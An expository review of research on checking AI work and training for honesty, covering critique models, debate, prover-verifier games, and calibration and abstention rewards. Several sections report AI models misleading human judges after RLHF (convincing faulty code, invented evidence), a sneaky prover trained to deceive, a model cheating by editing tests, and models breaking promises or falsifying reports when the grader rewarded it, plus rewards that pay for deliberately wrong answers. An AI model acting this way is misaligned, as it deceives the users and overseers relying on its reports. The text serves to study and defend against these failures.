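In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Leike, then at OpenAI, wanted AI systems to do alignment research and people to evaluate it, a plan that relied on this claim. Besides examples from mathematics, he noted that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. A paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions.

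That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. At 77% agreement, two committees with that acceptance rate would each reject 46% of the papers the other accepted.

Leike also gave counterexamples. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test what is in them, so low-quality products often flood the market. He warned that work designed to fool its evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary work, and that rewriting a piece of code may be easier than finding a flaw someone has hidden in it.

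John Wentworth (2024) argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that supplements are closer to the rule than the exception. He was explaining his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who, as he sees it, thinks checking is generally easy. Wentworth expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find flaws he had never noticed but would have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects similar unnoticed flaws when people delegate research to AI, because they often don't know what to look for.

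Wentworth concedes that this would be costly to test, and commenters on his essay made two good replies. One is that a fridge with unnoticed flaws is still far better than one the buyer could have made. The other is that a reviewer who can't follow a piece of work can reject it or ask for a simpler version, so the dangerous errors are the ones in work the reviewer is confident about.

Both arguments apply to a summary of a 300-page report on a medical trial. If the summary gives the wrong number of patients, a reader can find the relevant page and catch the error in a minute, even though the summary took hours to write. Leike's argument works for this error. Wentworth's works if the summary leaves out that the trial excluded pregnant women, because the reader would have to go through the report to notice. But if someone points out the omission and gives the page, the reader can confirm it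 in a minute. Models are trained to write critiques because checking a claimed flaw can be easy even when finding the flaw is hard.

### Critiques as help for the judge

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI fine-tuned models to summarise one aspect of a story or article and to criticise such summaries. People who saw up to eight model-written critiques while looking for flaws in a summary reported about 50% more flaws than people who saw none. Most of the models' critiques were about omissions, the type of flaw readers are least likely to spot alone.

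Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to detect, to check whether people were accepting bad critiques. People found the flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with the help of critiques. The share of valid critiques was almost the same in both groups (71% with help and 73% without). Even with help and no time limit, people missed more than half of the hidden flaws, in texts of only a few thousand tokens.

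Saunders and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model's critiques mention all the flaws that the model can detect. They compared three ways of getting an answer from the same model:

- **Generator.** Take one answer.
- **Discriminator.** Sample two answers and keep the one that the model rates less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critique.** Sample two answers, have the model criticise both, ask a person how serious each critique is, and keep the answer with the less serious one. An invalid critique counts as the least serious.

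One measure was how often people preferred the selected answer to the first of the two samples. A perfect selector would score 75%, because half the time it would select the first sample, which counts as a tie and is worth half a win. The method extends to *best-of-N* selection, which picks from N samples and has a maximum score of 1 − 1/(2N).

Choosing among summaries by the model's own ratings worked better than choosing by its critiques. The model was detecting some flaws without explaining them, and this *discriminator-critique gap* did not shrink as the models got larger. The gap also appeared on logic puzzles, but critiques worked better than ratings on addition and reading comprehension. Critiques had an advantage in this comparison because a person or a program checked whether each one was valid, and nothing checked the ratings.

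There are several reasons why a model might recognise a flawed answer without explaining the flaw. Its rating can rely on clues that don't identify the flaw, such as a style it associates with writers whose summaries are often flawed. A critique has to say what is wrong, and some problems are hard to put into words. The models had also learned to write critiques by imitating people, so they were unlikely to raise a problem that no person would have raised. Leike found the gap between recognising and explaining flaws surprisingly small, but worried that it did not shrink with model size.

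Researchers have since tried other ways to help judges. McAleese and colleagues (2024) reported that model-written critiques help catch bugs in model-written code. Much of the other work is on *debate*, in which two models or people argue for different answers in front of a judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) review the mixed results in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debate did not make people more accurate when they had little time. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that people judged better after a debate than after hearing one adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that models trained only to be persuasive, with no answer key, helped both people and weaker models to judge.

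That last result is the most encouraging for cases with no reference answer. However, these experiments mostly used questions about stories, and the debaters' main advantage over the judge was that they could read and quote the text. A judge who has the text but can't follow the reasoning might benefit less from debate.

### Training that makes errors more convincing

Saunders and colleagues did not go on to train a generator on people's approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) came close in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). As in most such training, the reward was an automatic imitation of human approval. Real people then judged answers from before and after training.

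In the first task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The reward came from a second model that imitated human judgements. One version of this reward model learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The second task was programming. A pilot study showed that people usually tested a program with two or three simple inputs, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

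Of the judges, 35 were experienced readers who had three minutes per question. The other 10 were students who knew Python, and they had ten minutes per program and could run it. None of the judges knew which model had written what. The last row of the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | Questions, reward from general preferences | Programming |
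|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three settings. With the first reward, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time.

In the programming task, the judges approved more wrong programs because the programs had changed, not because the judges had become careless. They spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and tried more varied tests. If these students had been labelling a fixed set of programs, they would have gone on missing about 30% of the faulty ones. Training the model on an imitation of their approval raised that share to 48%, because it favoured the kinds of faulty program they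 tended to miss.

The original model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a judge wrote, but the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five of the judge's tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the dataset's own tests, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. In the question task, both models invented evidence, but the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments were less likely to be self-contradictory.

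Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

They then tried to catch the faulty programs with a probe of the model's internal activity. The same method had reached an AUROC of 99.3% on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. On the programs from this experiment, it was not much better than guessing. A detector that works on deliberately planted deception may therefore miss misleading text that arises by accident in ordinary training.

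The experiment's design partly caused the programming result, because passing more than the two easiest tests earned the model no extra reward. Still, that reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). The time limits also matter, because most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens, and three minutes was only enough to search for a few passages. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the judges could give only a right-or-wrong verdict and a level of confidence. Wen and colleagues did not test whether experts, or people with more time, would have been fooled as often.

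### Training for solutions that are easy to check

Kirchner and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tried to train a generator whose work people could check quickly. They used school mathematics problems and two kinds of model: a large *prover* that writes solutions and a much smaller *verifier* that scores them. A prompt tells the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover should write wrong ones that it accepts. One round of training goes like this:

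1. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover in both roles by reinforcement learning against this verifier.
3. Stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as well as the helpful prover's correct ones.
4. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, reset both models to their starting state and begin again.

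The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role:

- If V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1.
- If V′ is positive and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky), the reward is V′.
- If V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role, the reward is −V′.

If a solution scores 0.6 above average, the helpful prover gets 0.6 when it is correct and −0.6 when it is wrong. A correct solution that scores below average gets −1, so the helpful prover does better with a convincing wrong solution than with an unconvincing correct one. This was deliberate, and a reward that put correctness first worked less well, possibly because the two roles developed different styles, which let the verifier tell the roles apart without checking the mathematics.

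For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became the most accurate prover, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

With the prover-verifier game, the helpful prover's accuracy rose from round to round, and people became faster and more accurate at checking its solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The prover was more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the model trained only on right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. They suggest it might be avoidable if one model solved the problem in whatever way worked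 best and another rewrote the solution for readers.

The same training also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people, who caught fewer of its errors in later rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. They suggest using the sneaky prover's solutions to train models that write critiques.

The method worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. At 1/10,000, training was unstable, perhaps because a model that small can't check the mathematics at all. When the two were the same size, the prover became accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier as large as itself.

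Both models also need an answer key for training. When the researchers removed correctness from the prover's reward and used only the verifier's score, the prover eventually learned to exploit the verifier. They let each round run until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. Retraining the verifier on these failures generally made it harder to exploit, but people did not get better at checking the solutions. The method therefore helps when checkers are short of time, but not yet when nobody knows the answer. A prover trained on problems with known answers might still write clearly about other problems, but the study used only one set of easy problems and did not test this.

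### Models that side with the grader

Wen and colleagues' models learned particular ways of getting errors past a judge. A generator might also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and producing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like a well-behaved one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

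Their method is to give a model false beliefs that set the grader against someone else. They fine-tune two copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one harmless coding style and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. The researchers then measure

gap = (rate of a style when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (rate of that style when users prefer it and the grader doesn't)

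A positive gap means the model favours what the grader wants. The documents describe what people and graders want but never show a model acting on those preferences, so the model can't copy the behaviour. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be easier, but models sometimes recognise that as a test.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 29 percentage points in favour of the grader over users. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of it on programming tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. That version had a gap of 83 points, although the invented documents never mentioned editing tests.

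Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later snapshots sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. When the conflict was among users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, the gaps changed much less, so the models were not simply becoming more responsive to authority in general.

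One experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then giving it a task that required the tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
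|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Results were similar in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report. The late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, even though it looks very honest in the right-hand column. A reward-seeking generator could likewise write accurately about subjects where it expects a check and carelessly where nobody can check it.

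Højmark and colleagues did not test factual writing, though, and their evidence of a rising trend comes from a single training run. The trend was also weaker in two of the four main coding evaluations. Fine-tuning on the documents may have had side effects. In the early snapshot, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. The researchers also had to adjust the method extensively before it worked reliably, so finding no reward-seeking in a new model could simply mean that the model did not absorb the invented beliefs.

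## Training for calibration and for admitting ignorance

If a grader marks every answer right or wrong, a model has no incentive to admit ignorance, because "I don't know" scores zero and a guess might be right. Reinforcement learning for reasoning has mostly used this kind of reward, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Developers can penalise wrong answers so that abstaining sometimes scores better than guessing, or they can train the model to give a confidence estimate with its answer and reward it for accurate estimates. Both methods have worked in experiments with small models. But a penalty can also train a model to abstain on every question, and confidence estimates trained on one set of questions are much less reliable on others.

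### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never maximizes a model's expected score when a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including abstentions. The grader accepts at least one answer, so whatever probabilities the model assigns, some answer must have a chance of being right and an expected score above zero. Abstaining always scores zero. Even if a model has no information about a person's birthday, naming a date earns 1/365 of a point on average. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing.

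They also surveyed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10, and that model may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

A developer who chooses models by such scores will tend to choose ones that guess. The journal version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

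### Making errors cost something

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right expects to score

p − (1 − p)·L

This is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The developer sets L = t/(1 − t) so that answering has a positive expected value only above a chosen confidence t. The table shows the expected value of answering at three levels of confidence.

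| Threshold t | Penalty L | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

(The first version of the paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

C. K. Chow analysed this rule in 1970, and exams such as the earlier American SAT penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty. No single threshold suits every use, since a wrong capacity limit for a lift is much more dangerous than a wrongly expanded acronym. If the penalty is hidden, a model that is cautious enough for one use will be too cautious for another. Stating it lets the model follow one policy that is best at every threshold, answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the threshold t. They call this *behavioural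 calibration*. Anyone can test for it by varying the threshold and counting right and wrong answers, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

The journal version tested this on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also tested a simple precaution, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. The scores imply that the precaution cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%, but also cut its right answers from 49% to 42%, which made it worse on accuracy alone. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the precaution raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models' scores also rose.

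Stating the penalty also helped without the precaution, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. Kalai and colleagues did not train any of these models to follow a stated threshold.

### Rewards with three values

The simplest way to train for abstention is to use the threshold rule as the reward. *TruthRL* (2025) does this with GRPO, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at 50%.

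Suppose the policy answers a question eight times, and two answers are right, two are abstentions and four are wrong. With a reward of 1 or 0, the average is 0.25, and the abstentions and wrong answers are both 0.25 below it, so training discourages them equally. With the three-valued reward, the average is −0.25. The abstentions are now 0.25 above it and the wrong answers 0.75 below, so training favours abstaining over guessing. If six of the eight answers were right, one was wrong and one was an abstention, the average would be 0.625 and training would discourage the abstention.

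In *TruthRL*'s experiments, the right-or-wrong reward quickly reduced abstention almost to zero, while the three-valued reward kept some of it. Abstention became less common on questions where at least one sampled answer was right, so the policy was not just becoming more cautious on all questions.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining. They kept the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a reward of r for abstaining puts the threshold for answering at (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on four-option questions from medical entrance exams (the MedMCQA dataset), adding "I don't know" as a fifth option. The last two columns show the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

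| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Neither model abstained at −0.5, which makes sense because even a random guess among four options averages −0.5.

The reward clearly controls how often the models abstain, but it is less clear whether this helps. Before training, Qwen got 65% right and 27% wrong and abstained on 7% when the prompt offered "I don't know" and asked it to answer only if certain. Training with a reward of −0.25 or 0 reduced right answers without meaningfully reducing wrong ones. Only the reward of 0.3 cut errors substantially, but it also lowered the share of right answers by 17 points. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of several points could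 be chance.

On MATH, a set of competition problems with open answers, Granite said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised its right answers from 46% to 66%, but abstention stayed near zero because GRPO can reinforce only responses the model samples. Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning, on data in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". The resulting model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. They present this as halving the original model's errors. But compared with reinforcement learning alone, adding the fine-tuning step lowered wrong answers by 8 percentage points and right answers by 31.

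Jha and colleagues also tried choosing the "I don't know" examples by R-Tuning, an earlier supervised method that uses the questions the model gets wrong. On MATH, this did worse than choosing them at random, even though it should teach the model what it doesn't know. The model answered 21% of questions correctly and 34% incorrectly. They suspect that the fine-tuning data contained too many abstentions, because the fine-tuned model already abstained on about 60% of questions before reinforcement learning began.

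### Questions with missing information

Some questions don't include enough information to be answered, and a useful response states what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a problem that defines x and then asks for x² + y without defining y.

They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 worked examples, then used GRPO on a mixture in which about 30% of the questions were unanswerable. On unanswerable questions, the reward is 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what is missing, with a small language model as the judge. On answerable questions, the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for "I don't know".

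Under this reward, a model that can't solve an answerable question therefore does better to guess than to abstain. The reward trains the model to recognise defective questions rather than the limits of its own knowledge.

On the researchers' own test of about 2,900 questions, the model abstained on 68% of unanswerable questions after training, up from 9%, and correctly explained the problem in 55% of cases, up from 1%. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 52% and correctly explained the problem in 47%. The trained model's accuracy on answerable questions also rose, from 49% to 57%, while its rate of needless abstention barely changed, from 19% to 20%.

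The main test's questions came from the same sources and procedure as the fine-tuning examples, so two outside benchmarks are a better guide. On those benchmarks, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30% to 40% and from 82% to 91%. Prompting the original model, without any training, also achieved much of the gain on the main test. Its abstention rate rose to 59% when the prompt included five worked examples, only one of them unanswerable.

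Liang and colleagues also measured how much teaching a model to abstain lowers its accuracy on answerable questions. A version trained without unanswerable questions got 68% of the answerable ones right, 10 points more than the full model, but abstained on only 4% of the unanswerable ones. Removing the penalty for needless abstention made the model abstain more, on 82% of unanswerable questions and 36% of answerable ones.

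### How training can end in constant abstention

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a sensible penalty can lead a model to abstain on every question, as Granite did in the medical test. The problem is not specific to that one small model.

Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, and the model would get 95% right on half of the training questions and 20% right on the other half. Answering everything averages −0.7 points per question, answering nothing averages 0, and answering only the easy half averages +0.4. Training adjusts the model in small steps, however, and at first the large losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones. This makes the model less likely to answer any question, including the easy ones. Soon it rarely attempts an easy question, so it rarely earns the reward that would teach it to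 answer again.

The KL penalty should keep the model near its starting behaviour, but it fails for the same reason. Let the model answer with probability σ = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where training adjusts the number v from a starting value v₀. The push on v is

σ(1 − σ) · [p − (1 − p)·L − β(v − v₀)]

The terms with p come from the reward, and the term with β comes from the KL penalty. The factor σ(1 − σ) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand, so the penalty's pull back to normal behaviour weakens along with the reward signal. The average reward rises from −0.7 towards 0 during the collapse, which therefore looks like steady improvement on a chart.

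Che and colleagues tested this on trivia questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 held-out questions from the group it was good at, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. The model still got 94–97% right when forced to answer, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control run that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model's probability of answering fell just as quickly, stayed near zero for about 6,000 steps and then recovered on most of these questions, though this was a single run.

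The collapse can occur only when answering every question scores worse on average than abstaining. The medical results fit this condition. Granite got 47% right before training, below the 50% and 65% thresholds, and abstained on 78% and 100% of questions at those settings. Qwen got 67.5% right, above every threshold tested, and never collapsed. *TruthRL* also uses a 50% threshold, and Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions were easy enough to avoid the problem. Their own experiments used a mixture chosen to meet the condition, and the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. They did not test refusals written freely within an answer.

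GRPO can also distort the penalty for wrong answers. Its standard form subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven of eight samples abstain and one answers. After the division, a right answer counts as +2.65 and a wrong one as −2.65, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. Once answers have become rare, the model therefore learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident, even if the developer chose a penalty meant to require 90%.

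### Rewarding accurate confidence

As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. The developer then withholds low-confidence answers when the model is in use. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans had trained GPT-3 to state its confidence by fine-tuning it to predict how often it was right on similar questions. That taught the model to describe its accuracy but not to improve it.

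Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for both with one reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form shows why this works. The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It then earns p² on average, which grows with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.20. If another answer has a 70% chance, stating 0.7 earns 0.49.

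A *proper scoring rule* is a method of scoring stated probabilities in which stating the true probability gives the best expected score. One example is the squared error, often called the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950.

This reward is the threshold rule averaged over many thresholds. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that such averaging gives a reward for stated confidence that encourages both honesty and effort. Suppose someone draws a threshold t at random after the model states its confidence q, and counts the answer only if q is above t. If t has density 2(1 − t), low thresholds are more likely than high ones, and the average score is the reward that Damani and colleagues use. Training on that reward therefore prepares a model for all thresholds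 at once.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack information. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on. *Expected calibration error* is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, so 0 is perfect.

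| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | New datasets, accuracy | New datasets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness was right 63% of the time with a calibration error of 0.37, as you would expect if its stated confidence were near 100% for every answer. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). Adding the confidence term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point and almost eliminated the calibration error there.

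Asking a model to think about its uncertainty is a poor substitute for this training. When the researchers prompted the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence term had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

On the new datasets, its error was 0.21, half that of the untrained model but seven times its error on HotpotQA. Its AUROC hardly changed (0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 elsewhere), so it could still rank its answers about as well. But its confidence scores no longer matched its accuracy, so a threshold of 0.9 chosen on HotpotQA would not mean 90% accuracy in another field. A developer could choose a new threshold using labelled questions from that field, but an AUROC of 0.68 would still leave many confident errors.

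The model's confidence was also inconsistent. Its confidence in different answers to the same question should have added up to at most 1, but on new datasets the total was often higher.

### Rewards that pay for deliberate mistakes

A small change to the reward can give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. If the developer drops the reward for correctness and keeps only the penalty for squared error in stated confidence, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, scores −0.21 on average. An absurd answer given with 0% confidence scores 0, the highest possible score. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B this way, and its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four datasets.

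Keeping the reward for correctness but doubling the weight of the squared error is a subtler mistake. The expected reward for honest confidence becomes

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model does better by deliberately failing any question it would probably get wrong. Replacing the squared error with another proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, raises that threshold to 65%. Tan and colleagues measured the effect on a version of HotpotQA split by difficulty.

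| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20% | 6% | 2% |

Accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

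The proof guarantees that the best policy is honest and accurate, but training may not reach it. Doubling the weight made almost no difference on one mathematics dataset but reduced accuracy to zero on another. On that second dataset, a more elaborate reward that met all the conditions for honesty and effort still cut accuracy on easy problems from 53% to 33%.

Even the reward of Damani and colleagues increases very little when a model improves on its hardest questions. The expected reward is p², where p is the chance of a right answer, so raising p from 1% to 2% adds only 0.0003. Che and colleagues therefore give correctness twice the weight of the squared error. The expected reward is then p + p² (apart from a constant), and the same improvement adds about 0.01.

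They tried this on the mixture of questions that had made the 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of answers with high enough confidence to release rose from 47% to about 80%. In these runs, a linear probe supplied the confidence. No one has tested whether the method also prevents collapse when the model writes its confidence in words.

### Calibration without knowledge

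A calibrated model can still know very little, like the earlier one that gave every possible birthday a probability of 1/365. (Calibration here concerns the confidence a model states about an answer, whereas the lower bound on base models' errors concerned the probabilities they give to whole texts.)

Suppose one model is right 55% of the time and always states 55% confidence, and another is right 90% of the time and always states 100% confidence. The first has a calibration error of 0 and the second 0.10. The second is overconfident, but most people would find it more useful, and it also scores higher on the reward used by Damani and colleagues, averaging 0.80 against 0.30. Neither model's confidence helps a reader decide which answers to trust, because it never varies. Calibration error alone therefore doesn't show how much a model knows or whether it can recognise its own mistakes.

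Training for calibration mostly changes a model's statements about its knowledge. In the HotpotQA experiment, the confidence reward gave slightly lower accuracy than the ordinary reward on the training task, and neither reward improved accuracy much on other tasks. If the model lacks a fact, this training can at most lead it to abstain honestly or state low confidence.

### Why long answers need confidence for each claim

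Most of these experiments used questions with one short answer. A single confidence score is much less useful for a longer text, such as a biography. Suppose a model could write 50 claims about someone, 40 of them with a 99% chance of being true and 10 with a 60% chance. If errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are true is about 0.4%. A model that had to accept or reject the whole text would abstain at any sensible threshold, even though about 46 of the claims would be true.

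The threshold rule gives a much better result when it is applied to each claim. With t = 0.9, each of the 40 safer claims adds 0.9 to the expected score and each of the 10 doubtful ones subtracts 3, so the highest-scoring biography includes only the 40 safer claims. The model could also replace a doubtful claim with a vaguer one that it is at least 90% sure of, such as a decade instead of a year. Kalai and colleagues prefer this to printing probabilities, since few readers want to be told that a model is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

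Tan and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that trains a model to state its confidence in every sentence it writes. Each sentence gets a logarithmic score that depends on that confidence and on whether a judge finds the sentence correct. Used alone, this score favours obviously true sentences, and it also gives full marks to an obvious falsehood with a confidence of 0. Adding a point for every true claim would again encourage the model to pad its answers with easy, irrelevant facts.

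VeriScore's labels are also less reliable than an answer key because it rejects many true claims for lack of evidence. A model trained on these labels may state low confidence in obscure facts that it gets right.

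## Training for faithfulness to supplied sources

Detection is easier when the generator works from documents it was given. The detector can compare each sentence with those documents, so it needs no web search and is less likely to reject a true claim for lack of evidence. Many search engines and assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program retrieves a few passages relevant to the question and the model writes an answer from them. But the share of supported sentences is still a poor reward on its own, because a policy can raise it by copying the passages or by writing sentences that say almost nothing.

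### Rewarding entailment in summaries

In an early test on summarisation, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained models on BBC news articles from the XSum dataset. XSum uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary and gives the model only the rest. The opening sentence often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article. When people checked 100 of these references, they judged only 24% to be fully supported, so a model that imitates them learns to add details its source doesn't contain.

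The detector was an entailment classifier, which estimates whether one text follows from another. The reward combined the log-probability the classifier gave to the article entailing the summary with a KL penalty. For an 11-billion-parameter model, the share of summaries the classifier accepted rose from 64% to 95%, and the share that people judged fully supported rose from 27% to 57%. When the same classifier was used only to remove unsupported examples from the fine-tuning data, people judged 31% of summaries fully supported.

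The classifier couldn't detect most of the remaining errors. If the 100 articles that people checked were typical, it rejected at most half of the unsupported summaries before training and at most an eighth afterwards. Many of the errors were small additions. One summary correctly called a man an ambassador, but the article never mentioned his job.

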